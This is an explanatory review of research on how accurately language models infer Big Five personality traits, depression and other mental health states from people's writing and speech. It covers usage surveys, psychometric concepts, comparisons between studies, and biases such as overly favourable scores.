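# Language models as judges of personality and mental health: how accurate their verdicts are

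## What is being measured, and what counts as a correct verdict

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can read a passage and give a verdict on its writer, such as a score on a personality trait, a description of mood, or the name of a mental disorder. Psychologists spent decades trying to get such information from text by computer, mostly by counting words. A current model will give a verdict on request without any training examples for the task (zero-shot scoring), and anyone with an account can ask for one about themselves.

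Researchers use language models to measure people's personality and mental health. In *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) separate this use from two others that are often described in the same terms: having a model play a person with a given psychology, and testing the model's own psychological properties. Those two uses call for different standards. A model's verdict about a real person can be wrong, and checking it requires measuring that person in another way.

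People who ask a chatbot about themselves mostly want one of three things. Some want a personality profile, so they paste in their writing or ask a chatbot that remembers past conversations what it has inferred about them. Some want a reading of their present state, such as whether three weeks of bad sleep and flat moods look like depression or a hard month at work. Others want a diagnosis. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health conversations in large chatbot datasets, found that users in mental health conversations frequently described their main concern in order to identify a mental health problem.

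### How common the requests are

The best figures on how many people use AI for mental health come from general population polls. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. It found that 16% had used AI for mental health information or advice in the past year, and 11% had used it to look up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition. Among those aged 18 to 29, 28% had used it for mental health. Only 42% of the mental health users said they followed up with a professional, so for many of them the chatbot's answer may have been the only one they got. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reported in June 2026 that 25% of US adults use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, but that larger figure covers physical symptoms as well as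 mental ones.

In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed licensed psychologists in the United States, and 39% of them had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. The figure is the share of psychologists who had talked with at least one such patient, not the share of patients who diagnose themselves this way. The association invited 22,455 practitioners, of whom 19,727 were eligible and reachable, and 1,242 of those (6.3%) completed the questionnaire, as Dolan (2026) reports in *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap*. Psychologists with something to say about chatbots may well have been more likely to respond.

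In Spain, the booking platform Doctoralia surveyed nearly 1,000 psychologists and psychiatrists, and 53% of the psychiatrists who answered had also seen patients who arrived with a diagnostic hypothesis from an AI (reported in Montor, 2026, *Santé mentale : l’IA s’invite déjà trop loin dans les consultations*). In Britain, 197 practitioners who responded to the British Psychological Society reported a 49% rise over twelve months in patients using AI for support (reported in Newton, 2026, *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%*).

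Estimates of how many young people use chatbots for mental health support vary widely. In the United States, the share of adolescents and young adults who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year, according to Click2Houston's *Nearly 1 in 5 US teens and young adults* (2026). GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a November 2026 briefing from the US government's audit agency, also gives a figure of nearly one-fifth for Americans aged 12 to 21. But in England, only 2.7% of more than 24,000 secondary school students reported using chatbots for mental health support, according to Dolan's *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026). Differences in age and country must explain some of the gap. The wording of the questions probably explains a good deal more, since the American researchers asked about advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed,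 which is much broader than "mental health support".

People in distress are more likely than others to turn to generative AI for mental health support. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of generative AI users with severe psychological distress use it this way, compared with nearly a third of all adult users. Ueda (2026) found that the odds of using AI for mental health support were 1.71 times as high among people who screened positive for moderate to severe depression or anxiety. Disorders are therefore more common among people who ask for a verdict than in the general public, and any estimate of how often the verdict is right has to start from the rate in that group.

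Still, such conversations are a small part of chatbot use. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people, who donated them along with their answers to a depression questionnaire. Mental health made up 3.1% of conversations among people with few symptoms and 5.7% among those with moderate or worse symptoms. An AI model labelled the conversations, and the researchers call its labels exploratory. The health surveys don't count people who want a personality profile. The evidence that this request is familiar comes mostly from newspaper columns such as The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026), which offers readers ready-made prompts.

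### Traits, states and disorders

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or behave in a certain way. Personality researchers mostly work with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (the opposite of emotional stability). They measure these with self-report questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory (BFI) or scales from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free public collection. Respondents rate how much they agree with short statements about themselves, typically on a five-point scale, and the researcher averages the ratings for each trait. The resulting score is continuous, with no cut-off that separates extraverts from everyone else, and is meaningful mainly in comparison with other people's scores.

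States such as depression come and go. The standard instrument for depression is the PHQ-9, on which people rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms. Researchers often drop the item on thoughts of death or self-harm, which leaves the PHQ-8. As Sehgal and colleagues stress, the score measures how severe the symptoms are and is not a diagnosis.

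In one study, language models reading the same text were better at judging a trait, meaning how people differ from one another, than a state, meaning how one person's day differs from their usual day. Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, had 108 adults describe the most significant event of each day in a recording of about a minute, for two or three weeks. Each evening the participants also filled in an 81-item questionnaire. Six language models rated the transcripts for psychological problems, and the researchers averaged the six ratings. When the researchers compared people with one another over the whole period, the models' ratings and the questionnaire correlated at .42 on average. (A correlation, r, expresses how closely two sets of scores rank people in the same order, from -1 to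 1, with 0 meaning no relation.) When they compared each day with that person's usual day, the correlation was .28.

A disorder is a category defined by diagnostic criteria. For a major depressive episode, the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, together with significant distress or impairment. The clinician must also rule out other causes, such as a drug or a thyroid condition, and a history of mania changes the diagnosis. The nine items of the PHQ-9 questionnaire match the nine symptoms, but its total score does not rule out these alternatives. Structured clinical interviews are used for that. A trained person asks set questions, follows up on the answers and decides whether the criteria are met. This judgment depends heavily on context. Ringwald and colleagues give the example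 of someone who reports feeling stressed, which may be quite normal before a high-stakes job interview but could point to impairment if the cause was a minor hassle that became overwhelming.

Many users would rather know their type on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into sixteen types by four either-or letters, such as E for extraversion or I for introversion. A type is a worse target for a model than a set of trait scores. Most people score near the middle of each scale, where the MBTI separates one letter from the other, so two nearly identical people can get opposite letters while a mild and an extreme introvert get the same one. McCrae and Costa showed in 1989 that the four scales largely track extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. The MBTI has no counterpart to neuroticism, the trait most closely tied to depression and anxiety. Naming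 the right type therefore gives less information than getting the trait scores roughly right, and a wrong type may result from only a small error on one scale.

### What makes a measure good

Reliability is how consistent a measure's results are when it is repeated or when its two halves are compared. For the diary ratings, Ringwald and colleagues report an average split-half reliability of .70. They had set the models to answer as consistently as possible, but a model that always gives the same page the same score may still score another page by the same writer quite differently. A user who pastes in one email cannot see this. A reliable measure can also be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos light.

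Validity is about whether a score measures what it is named for. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Discriminant validity, which is easy to forget, is weaker agreement with measures of different things. Suppose a model only picks up how unhappy a text sounds and reports this under five headings. Its "depression" score would correlate with a depression questionnaire, but it would correlate nearly as well with questionnaires on anxiety, hostility and loneliness, because all five scores would measure the same thing. In the diary study, the models' ratings mostly showed discriminant validity. Each rating correlated most strongly with the questionnaire score for the same kind of problem, with correlations of .32 to .61 between scores averaged over the whole period.

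Yes-or-no verdicts are scored with different measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with a disorder whom the model correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without the disorder whom it correctly clears. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its positive verdicts that are correct. Someone who receives a positive verdict cares about PPV, which depends on the base rate (how common the condition is in the group) as well as on the quality of the test.

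Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify, from people's messages to ChatGPT, who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. They used a simple statistical classifier based on word categories, not a chatbot's own judgement. Of the 766 participants, 195 scored 10 or more. The classifier's sensitivity was .487 and its PPV was .341, which imply that it found about 95 of the 195 and missed about 100. It flagged about 279 people in all, of whom about 184, or two in three, were below the threshold, so its specificity was about 68%. Flagging people at random would have given a PPV of about 25%, the base rate in the sample. The classifier therefore did better than chance, but the researchers judged it insufficient for screening.

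They also report an AUROC of .591, which summarizes performance over all possible thresholds. It means that if one person is picked at random from each group, the one with more symptoms gets the higher score 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Unlike PPV, the AUROC does not change merely because the condition is rarer or more common among the people tested, so a respectable AUROC can occur with a poor PPV.

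### The standard has errors of its own

All of these numbers compare a verdict with an imperfect reference standard. Self-reports are biased because people flatter themselves, let today's mood affect how they remember the last two weeks, and compare themselves with the people around them. A moderately tidy person in an untidy family, for example, may claim high conscientiousness. When a model reads a person's own account of their life, the same bias can affect both the account and the self-report used to check the verdict. Someone who habitually overstates their distress will do so in both a diary and a questionnaire, and the agreement between the two will look like accuracy.

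One check is to have a spouse, relative or close friend fill in a Big Five questionnaire about the person. Their answers typically correlate with the person's own at about .40 to .60, which is the usual benchmark for a model's personality scores. Connelly and Ones combined the results of many such studies in 2010 and found that agreement rises with closeness and is higher for visible traits such as extraversion. A model that reached .50 from text would be about as accurate as a good friend by this measure. That would not mean it knows the same things, because the friend has seen the person in many situations and the model has only their writing.

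Psychiatric diagnosis is less reliable than it looks. Before the DSM-5 was published, its developers ran field trials at academic centres in the United States and Canada, in which two clinicians saw the same patient separately, between four hours and two weeks apart. Regier and colleagues published the results in 2013 as kappa values, which measure agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was .67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, .54 for borderline personality disorder, .46 for schizophrenia, .28 for major depressive disorder and .20 for generalised anxiety disorder.

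Suppose two clinicians each diagnose depression in 30% of their patients. With a kappa of .28, when one of them diagnoses depression, the other does so in only about half the cases. With a kappa of .67, the figure for post-traumatic stress disorder, the second clinician would agree in roughly three in four. The trial clinicians used their normal style of interviewing. Structured interviews tend to produce higher agreement, which is why researchers prefer them as a standard. But depression and anxiety, on which two experts were most likely to disagree, are among the conditions people most often ask chatbots about.

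The same instrument can also get very different results depending on the standard it is compared with. In 2019, Levis and colleagues pooled data from 17,357 people who had taken both the PHQ-9 and a diagnostic interview. With the usual threshold of 10, the questionnaire had a sensitivity of .88 and a specificity of .85 against semi-structured interviews, which leave room for clinical judgement. Against fully scripted interviews that lay interviewers can read out, its sensitivity was 5 to 22 percentage points lower, depending on the threshold. The choice of standard matters for language models too. Ganesan and colleagues, whose work Ringwald and colleagues cite, had a model rate depression from people's short descriptions of it. Its ratings correlated at .81 with those of experts and at .46 with the writers' own questionnaire scores. The first correlation shows that the model was nearly as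 good as an expert at judging depression from a short text, but the second is closer to what the writer of the text wants to know.

### What a correlation means for one person

Most studies of personality and symptom scoring report correlations, which describe a whole group. A user has one score and would like to know whether it is right. The simplest version of that question is whether the model puts the person on the correct side of the median: more extraverted than most people, or less? If both the model's scores and the reference scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the answer is

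chance of the correct side = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The formula comes from a bit of geometry. Plot each person as a point, in coordinates that make the cloud of points perfectly round. The median of the reference scores is then a straight line through the centre, and so is the median of the model's scores. The angle between these two lines is arccos(r), so they coincide when r is 1 and stand at right angles when r is 0. The model goes wrong for the people in the two wedges between the lines, and because the cloud is round, those wedges hold a share arccos(r)/π of everyone. Taking that from 1 gives the formula.

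| Correlation (r) | Correct side of the median | Remaining spread in the reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| .12 | 53.8% | 99% |
| .30 | 59.7% | 95% |
| .44 | 64.5% | 90% |
| .60 | 70.5% | 80% |
| .80 | 79.5% | 60% |

The last column shows how much uncertainty remains once the model's score is known. It is the square root of 1 − r², expressed as a share of the original standard deviation of people's scores. At r = .44, a respectable result in this field, the range of plausible values for one person shrinks by only a tenth.

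These figures are averages over everyone, and accuracy depends on how far the model's score is from the middle. For people scored near the middle, the verdict is close to chance. For someone the model places one and a half standard deviations above the mean, still at r = .44, the chance that they really are above the median is about 77%. Strong verdicts therefore deserve more trust than moderate ones, provided the model's scores are properly spread and do not cluster at the extremes. The human benchmark is modest too, since a friend whose ratings correlate at .40 to .60 with the person's self-report places them on the correct side of the median only 63% to 70% of the time by that same measure.

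The same formula shows how unstable personality types are. Suppose scores on each of the four MBTI scales correlate at .80 when people retake the test, which is decent reliability. If the cut falls at the median, each letter has a 79.5% chance of staying the same. If the scales are also independent, all four letters stay the same for only 40% of people. A retest correlation of .90 raises this to just 54%. Actual retests give similar results. Pittenger reported in a 1993 review of the research that as many as half of test-takers get a different type after five weeks. A model can't be expected to match a type label when the test itself often gives the same person a different one.

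Unreliable measures also drag correlations down. The rule is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

where the true r is the correlation that measures without random error would show. Take an observed correlation of .42, a reliability of .70 for the model's scores and an assumed .80 for the questionnaire. The square root of .70 × .80 is .75, and .42 divided by .75 is about .56. Part of what looks like the model's ignorance is noise, and some of the noise is in the questionnaire. (The .42 and .70 match the diary study, but the statistical model there had already removed some day-to-day noise, so .56 would be too generous as a correction of its result.)

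Researchers use this correction to estimate how well a method could do in principle. It would mislead a user, who gets the model's score with all its noise. For a user, it makes sense to correct only for the questionnaire's errors, since the aim is to learn about the trait and the questionnaire is only a way to check the model's score. Dividing the correlation of .42 by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, .80, gives .47, which corresponds to a 66% chance that the model places someone on the correct side of the median.

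## Scoring personality from writing and speech

To score someone's personality with a language model, a researcher picks a text, asks the model for a score several times, averages the scores and compares the average with the person's own answers to a personality questionnaire. A user who pastes in some writing and asks what kind of person wrote it skips the repetition, the averaging and the comparison.

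Until recently, a computer had to learn to score personality from thousands of people who had supplied both texts and questionnaires. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested whether ChatGPT could do it without this training. Peters and Matz gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 people's Facebook posts and asked for Big Five scores. The scores correlated with self-reports at .29 on average, about as well as those of models trained for the task. A correlation of that size puts 59% of people on the correct side of the median. The errors were smaller for women and younger people on several traits. Both models are now obsolete, but newer ones have not brought a steady improvement. Later results range from no relation to self-reports to agreement as good as a close friend's.

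### From a text to a score

Language models score personality more accurately when they have more text, up to a point. *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used interview transcripts averaging almost 3,000 words. When GPT-4.1 mini was given only the first 100 words, most correlations between its scores and people's self-reports were below .06. With 1,000 words, the correlations rose to .22 for agreeableness and .21 for conscientiousness, and the full transcript did no better.

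The prompt usually takes one of two forms. In direct scoring, the model gives a number for each trait. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, asked for scores from 1.0 to 5.0 in half steps, while Piastra and Catellani, in *On the emergent capabilities of ChatGPT 4 to estimate personality traits*, used a scale from −0.5 to +0.5. In item-level prompting, the model fills in a questionnaire as the person would, and the researcher scores the answers in the usual way. On the ten-item BFI-10, for example, the model rates statements such as "tends to be lazy" and "gets nervous easily". Item-level prompting had no clear advantage in the interview study, although items are more concrete than traits and so ought to be easier for the model to rate. The best correlation was .27 for a single item and .25 for a directly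 scored trait.

Researchers can also ask the model to reason before it answers, for example by summarising the tone of the text, listing the passages that bear on each trait and justifying its scores. This made little difference to accuracy in the interview studies, but it made different models disagree more. Without the reasoning step, agreement between three models on the same person ranged from .54 to .76 for the traits where Zhu and colleagues give a range, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. With the reasoning step, agreement fell to between .11 and .34.

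Repeating a request shows how much a score varies by chance. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, sent each prompt five times and averaged the scores. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini three times on interviews with 50 people, shuffling the order of the segments, and got nearly the same trait scores each time. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between people rather than between runs, was at least .81 for every trait and rounded to 1.00 for conscientiousness. On these same interviews, the model's scores barely matched the self-reports.

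### Why some traits show in words

In 1995 the psychologist David Funder set out four conditions for judging a trait correctly. The person must do something relevant to the trait, and the judge must be able to observe it, notice it and interpret it correctly. A language model may be very good at noticing and interpreting, but it can't make up for a text that contains nothing relevant to the trait.

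Yang and Li (2026), in *From direct scoring to cue integration*, show that accuracy depends heavily on what people are asked to talk about. At workplace training sessions in China, 374 people, mostly young employees, filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. About a day later, they looked at a picture full of numbered characters and said aloud which was most like them at work, in the family and among friends, and which they liked most and least. GPT-5.4 then scored the transcripts directly. Its scores correlated with the self-reports at .46 for extraversion but only .09 to .18 for the other four traits.

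The task explains much of this pattern. People explaining which character they chose in a social scene can hardly avoid talking about whether they join in or hold back. The picture gave them little reason to talk about art or ideas, which would have shown openness. Employees at a training session also have good reasons not to mention their anxieties, and their conscientiousness is hard to judge because everyone there is likely to talk about being reliable.

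Yang and Li had GPT-5.4 extract specific cues before any scoring, and the clearest cues were again about extraversion. Signs of sociability correlated with self-reported extraversion at .31, and signs of reserve at −.34. Cues for the other traits correlated in the expected direction but were weaker or rare. For example, a habit of checking and ordering things correlated with conscientiousness at .18, and settling quickly on one interpretation correlated with openness at −.19.

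Longer texts about a whole life give more traits a chance to appear. In *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model on life-story interviews with about 1,400 Americans aged 55 to 64, then looked at which passages it weighted most heavily. For openness, these passages were about exploration, creativity and spirituality. For conscientiousness, they contained many work-related words such as "department", "specifications" and "training". For neuroticism, they were about coping, drug use and medical hardship. Such cues partly reflect what has happened to people, since someone who has had cancer will talk about medical hardship whether or not they are prone to worry.

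Older methods, which mostly count words, miss nearly all of this. Yang and Li trained a statistical model on 93 word categories from the same transcripts, and its scores correlated with self-reports at only .08 on average (ignoring sign). Counting words gives nearly the same result for "I love parties" and "I used to love parties", while a language model can distinguish them.

No trait is easy to read in every kind of text. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Reading or Misreading?*, tested GPT-4 and four small open models on student essays, Facebook posts and Reddit comments. Openness and agreeableness were the easiest traits to read, and extraversion and neuroticism were the hardest. For openness and extraversion, this is nearly the reverse of the Chinese result.

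### Streams of thought and video diaries

The best evidence for zero-shot scoring comes from *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026). The study used two samples, totaling more than 160 people. One group recorded whatever was on their minds, and the other kept short daily video diaries. Seven commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, read each transcript and answered personality questions as if they were the speaker.

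The models' scores agreed with the self-reports about as well as, or better than, three established benchmarks: other people's ratings, repeated reports from daily life, and purpose-built text models. The Kent State University team behind the interview studies calls the agreement moderate, its term for correlations between .3 and .5. If the correlations are in that range, the models would place a user with a typical result on the correct side of the median about 60% to 67% of the time.

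Results differed from model to model, and Wright and colleagues got the strongest agreement by averaging the scores of all the models. The gain from averaging follows a simple rule. If k models each correlate with self-report at r, and with each other at ρ, then

correlation of the average = r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

assuming that every model's scores have the same spread. Take seven models with r = .40 and ρ = .70. Their average correlates with self-report at .46. Even an unlimited number of such models would reach only .48, because averaging removes the errors that are peculiar to one model and leaves the errors they share. It can't rescue a poor result either. With r = .05, seven models reach .06. A user who asks one chatbot gets none of this gain.

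The scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour in daily life, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*. This is useful evidence, because a score that only reflected how someone fills in questionnaires would not necessarily predict how they behave. The link with diagnosis is harder to interpret, because people in therapy may mention it when they talk about their day, and a model that picks up on this would give them a high neuroticism score without having inferred much.

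The study did not test the models against the judgements of participants' own friends or family. It compared them with the level of agreement that earlier studies had found for friends and relatives of other people. The university's announcement mentions the lack of a direct test, but only after opening with the claim that AI may understand a person better than close family and friends do. The samples were also small, with 160 people split between two of them. Even in a single sample of 160, an observed correlation of .40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about .26 to .52, and the range is wider for smaller samples.

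### The same approach on 555 interviews

Zhu and colleagues got a very different result from interviews with 555 US adults, who came from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. The participants included firefighters, patients with multiple sclerosis, people recruited after an injury or trauma, first-year college students and other adults from the community. Interviewers asked them what they had done the day before and then about experiences such as a frightening event or coping with their work. Of these participants, 518 had also completed the BFI-10, which has just two items per trait.

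Four models scored the transcripts, and no correlation between their scores and the self-reports exceeded .27. For the item "is outgoing, sociable", the correlation was negative for every model tested on it. When the researchers sorted people into low, moderate and high on each trait, the models agreed with the self-reports barely more often than chance (the highest kappa was .11).

In a follow-up, *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with slightly refined prompts and GPT-5 mini, one of the same four models. The results were no better, with a correlation of .16 for conscientiousness and correlations between −.09 and .07 for the other four traits.

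One participant described a week full of recruitment events, group activities and friends in their interview. The model gave them an extraversion score of 4.5 out of 5, but their own score was 2.0. A busy week is a poor guide to someone's usual behaviour, and a human interviewer might have asked whether it was typical. The model also gave a high conscientiousness score because the participant mentioned finished assignments, although they also talked about waking up late and feeling disorganised.

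### Models trained on labelled text

The interviews may still contain information about personality that a general model fails to use. Researchers check this by training models on texts from people whose questionnaire scores are known, then testing the models on other people.

One method uses a language model to turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. A regression then finds the combination of these numbers that best predicts each trait. Another method, fine-tuning, adjusts the language model itself until its answers match the known questionnaire scores. In both cases, the model learns how people in the training group talk and how they fill in the questionnaire.

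Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest. The correlations rose to about .7 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness. Yang and Li used a language model to extract cues and a trained statistical model to turn them into scores. This did better on average than direct scoring, but they point out that the gain may come as much from the training as from the cues.

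| Method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly (Yang and Li) | .14 | .09 | .46 | .18 | .13 |
| Extracted cues plus training (Yang and Li) | .15 | .29 | .44 | .24 | .20 |
| GPT-5 mini, asked directly (Zhu and colleagues) | −.03 | .16 | −.09 | .07 | −.03 |
| Embeddings plus regression (Zhu and colleagues) | .06 | .57 | .25 | .53 | .25 |
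| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, two runs (Zhu and colleagues) | −.09, −.14 | .69, .72 | .39, .17 | .63, .63 | .42, .40 |
| Model trained on life stories (Hussain and colleagues) | at least .55 | at least .55 | at least .71 | at least .66 | at least .72 |

Hussain and colleagues report R², the share of the variation in self-reports that the model's scores account for, so the last row gives its square root, the lowest correlation compatible with it. Their reference standard, a 240-item questionnaire, was far better than the BFI-10. But the result depends heavily on how the model combines the passages of a transcript. When they swapped the component that does this for another standard one, R² fell from .30–.52 to .10–.20. The result needs to be replicated on other people's life stories.

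Trained models also did better in other comparisons. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* used a large sample of answers to open-ended questions and found that agreement with self-report rose with the amount of customisation and was lowest for zero-shot scoring. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* reported that trained models outperformed zero-shot scoring by GPT-4o.

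The figures of .6 and .7 from the Kent State interviews are suspiciously high, though. They exceed the usual agreement between a person and their spouse, even though they come from a very noisy two-item measure. The model may be recognising which group a person belongs to rather than detecting their personality. The sample combines five studies, each with its own questions, and a trained model can easily learn to tell a firefighter's interview from a student's. If the groups also differed in their average scores, recognising the group would be enough to predict the score fairly well.

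Two details fit this explanation. First, the average self-rating was 2.63 for agreeableness and 2.74 for conscientiousness, both below the midpoint of 3. People normally rate themselves above the midpoint on both traits, and the averages in the Chinese sample come to about 3.6 and 3.5 on the same scale. So at least some of the groups must have had unusually low scores, either because their members really differed or because of how the studies recorded the answers. Second, the trained models predicted these two traits best.

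More training data did not help. With one embedding model, a regression trained on 82 people reached a correlation of .58 for conscientiousness, compared with .48 for one trained on all 414. Learning to tell five kinds of interview apart should take far fewer examples than learning to score personality, so the regressions may have been detecting the kind of interview instead. Correlations within each of the five groups would show whether they were.

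### What explains the gap

Wright et al. and the Kent State group asked similar questions of similar models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Their studies used different texts, questionnaires, prompts, models and participants, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

The short questionnaire's unreliability can explain only part of the difference. In the interview sample, the internal consistency of the BFI-10 ranged from .43 for openness to .69 for conscientiousness. By the rule for unreliable measures given earlier, if a model's scores correlated at .50 with an error-free measure, their correlation with the BFI-10 would be .33 for openness and .42 for conscientiousness, not zero.

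Prompting is unlikely to be the cause. Both groups used item-level questions, and the Kent State group also tried direct scoring and step-by-step reasoning. Transcript preparation doesn't seem to be the cause either, even though it could change a sentence's meaning. For the 2025 study, the researchers removed punctuation and common "stopwords" with a standard software list that includes "I", "my" and "not", so "I was not happy" becomes "happy". But in the 2026 follow-up, they gave GPT-5 mini the original conversations, including the interviewer's questions, and the correlations stayed near zero.

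The interview studies mostly used small or cheap models. Larger ones might do better, but they probably wouldn't close the gap on their own. GPT-5.4 is much stronger than GPT-5 mini, and it still got only .09 to .18 for four of the five traits in the Chinese study. Different models also tended to agree about the interviewees, so they were evidently responding to something in the transcripts, but it had little to do with how the interviewees described themselves.

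The remaining possible explanations are the texts and the people, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that the texts are part of the explanation. When people talk freely, their choice of topic reveals something about them. Firefighters who are all asked about a frightening call don't get to choose the topic, and their answers depend a good deal on what happened on the call. Daily diaries have a further advantage because unusual days average out over several entries, whereas one busy week could dominate an interview transcript.

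Pooling the five groups may also have lowered the zero-shot correlations. If people in one group rated themselves low for reasons unrelated to how they talk, only a trained model could learn to adjust for this. That would explain why zero-shot scoring did so badly on the same interviews where fine-tuning did so well. It would also mean that the near-zero results understate how well a chatbot can score an ordinary text. On present evidence, a correlation of about .4 seems realistic for free, personal talk over several occasions, and considerably less for a short text on a set topic.

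### Good ranking, wrong level

A model can rank people correctly and still give them the wrong scores. Suppose five people fill in an agreeableness questionnaire, and a model scores them on the same 1-to-5 scale.

| Person | Own score | Model's score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 3.5 | +2.0 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| Carla | 2.5 | 4.0 | +1.5 |
| Dev | 3.5 | 4.0 | +0.5 |
| Emma | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 |

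The correlation is .92, better than any study has achieved. Yet every score is too favourable, by 1.2 points on average, and Ana, who considers herself quite disagreeable, learns that she is fairly agreeable. The average squared error divides into three parts:

average squared error = (difference in means)² + (difference in spreads)² + 2 × spread of own scores × spread of model's scores × (1 − r)

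where "spread" is the standard deviation. Here the total of 1.80 consists of 1.44 for the level, 0.31 for the spread and 0.05 for the ranking. The correlation affects only the last part. In fact, the model does worse than someone who ignores the texts and gives everyone the average of 2.7, which would produce an average squared error of 0.86. Researchers report this as a negative R².

A researcher who has everyone's self-reports can correct such scores. In this example, multiplying the model's score by 2.29 and subtracting 6.21 turns Ana's 3.5 into 1.8. Ana can't do this herself, because she doesn't know how the model scores other people.

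Real studies show the same thing in a milder form. In the Chinese sample, GPT-5.4's scores had a positive R² only for extraversion. For the other four traits, giving everyone the sample average would have been more accurate. Even for extraversion, R² was .07. The correlation was .46, so R² could have been .21 if the scores had had the right average and spread.

Several studies have found that models rate people too favorably. Derner and colleagues had 155 Czechs each write four letters: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored each letter separately. The researchers found a positivity bias in all five traits, but judged ChatGPT's overall performance competitive with that of two human raters who read the same letters. Di Cursi and colleagues interpret the results less favorably, noting that the raters and the writers' partners did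 consistently better than ChatGPT. People also try to look good in job applications, so scores based on them may be too favorable even if the model is unbiased.

In the interview study, the models placed nearly 300 more of the 518 people in the "high" group for agreeableness and conscientiousness than had placed themselves there. Part of this excess must come from the sample's unusually low self-ratings, because a model that scored these people as if they were a typical sample would have placed too many in the high group even without a bias toward flattering scores.

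Yang and Li found the largest errors among people with extreme scores. On their scale from 1 to 9, the 38 least agreeable people averaged 2.4, and GPT-5.4 gave them 6.8. The 26 people highest in neuroticism averaged 7.7, but GPT-5.4 gave them 5.3 and DeepSeek 3.2 gave them 4.1. The researchers interpret this as the models shifting scores toward a socially acceptable centre.

Most of the error would occur without any such pull. A model that can hardly tell disagreeable people from others can do no better than score them close to the sample average, which was 6.1. This explains all but about 0.7 points of the 4.4-point error for agreeableness. The average for neuroticism was 3.7, so both models scored the most neurotic people above average, but not nearly high enough. Someone with severe and lasting anxiety may well still be told that they are about as calm as most people.

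This matters most for people with depression, because depression goes with high neuroticism. There is little direct evidence about them. In a pilot by the Kent State group, accuracy differed between people with and without depressive symptoms, and the pattern varied between the two OpenAI models tested. But the pilot had only 102 participants, and most of its correlations were close to zero or negative, so it can't show which group a chatbot would judge less accurately.

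Models can also be biased towards answering yes when asked whether a text shows a trait. Di Cursi and colleagues tested this kind of question with either a short prompt or, for the four open models, a long one that described the trait in detail and listed typical behaviours and adjectives. The long prompt produced fewer unusable answers, but it made the models more likely to say the trait was present, whether it was or not. This is probably because a detailed description gives a model more things to find. Someone who asks a chatbot whether they are an introvert and lists typical signs may get a similarly biased answer.

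As a minimum standard, the researchers also required an F1 score, which combines sensitivity with PPV, of at least .5 both for people with the trait and for people without it. Only 13 of 135 combinations of model, prompt, trait and text met this standard. Some of the failures are due to the small size of four of the five models and the short Reddit texts, half of which had 25 words or fewer. The short prompt for the open models also told them to judge the text and not the person, which is not quite what the questionnaire measures.

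The answer format partly determines how extreme a score looks. When Zhu and colleagues asked for ratings of single items, the models avoided the neutral middle and chose the ends of the scale too often. In pilot tests for the Chinese study, models that scored from 1 to 5 mostly chose 3 and 4, so Yang and Li switched to a scale from 1 to 9. A user who reads "4.5 out of 5 for openness" can't tell whether the number reflects something striking in their writing or the model's tendency to favor certain scores.

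### Five traits or one impression

A personality profile has five scores, but a text may contain good evidence for only one of them. The model still scores the other four, because prompts like those above require a number for every trait and don't allow "not enough evidence" as an answer. These scores can be plausible because traits tend to be correlated. Extraverts, for example, are on average somewhat less neurotic than introverts.

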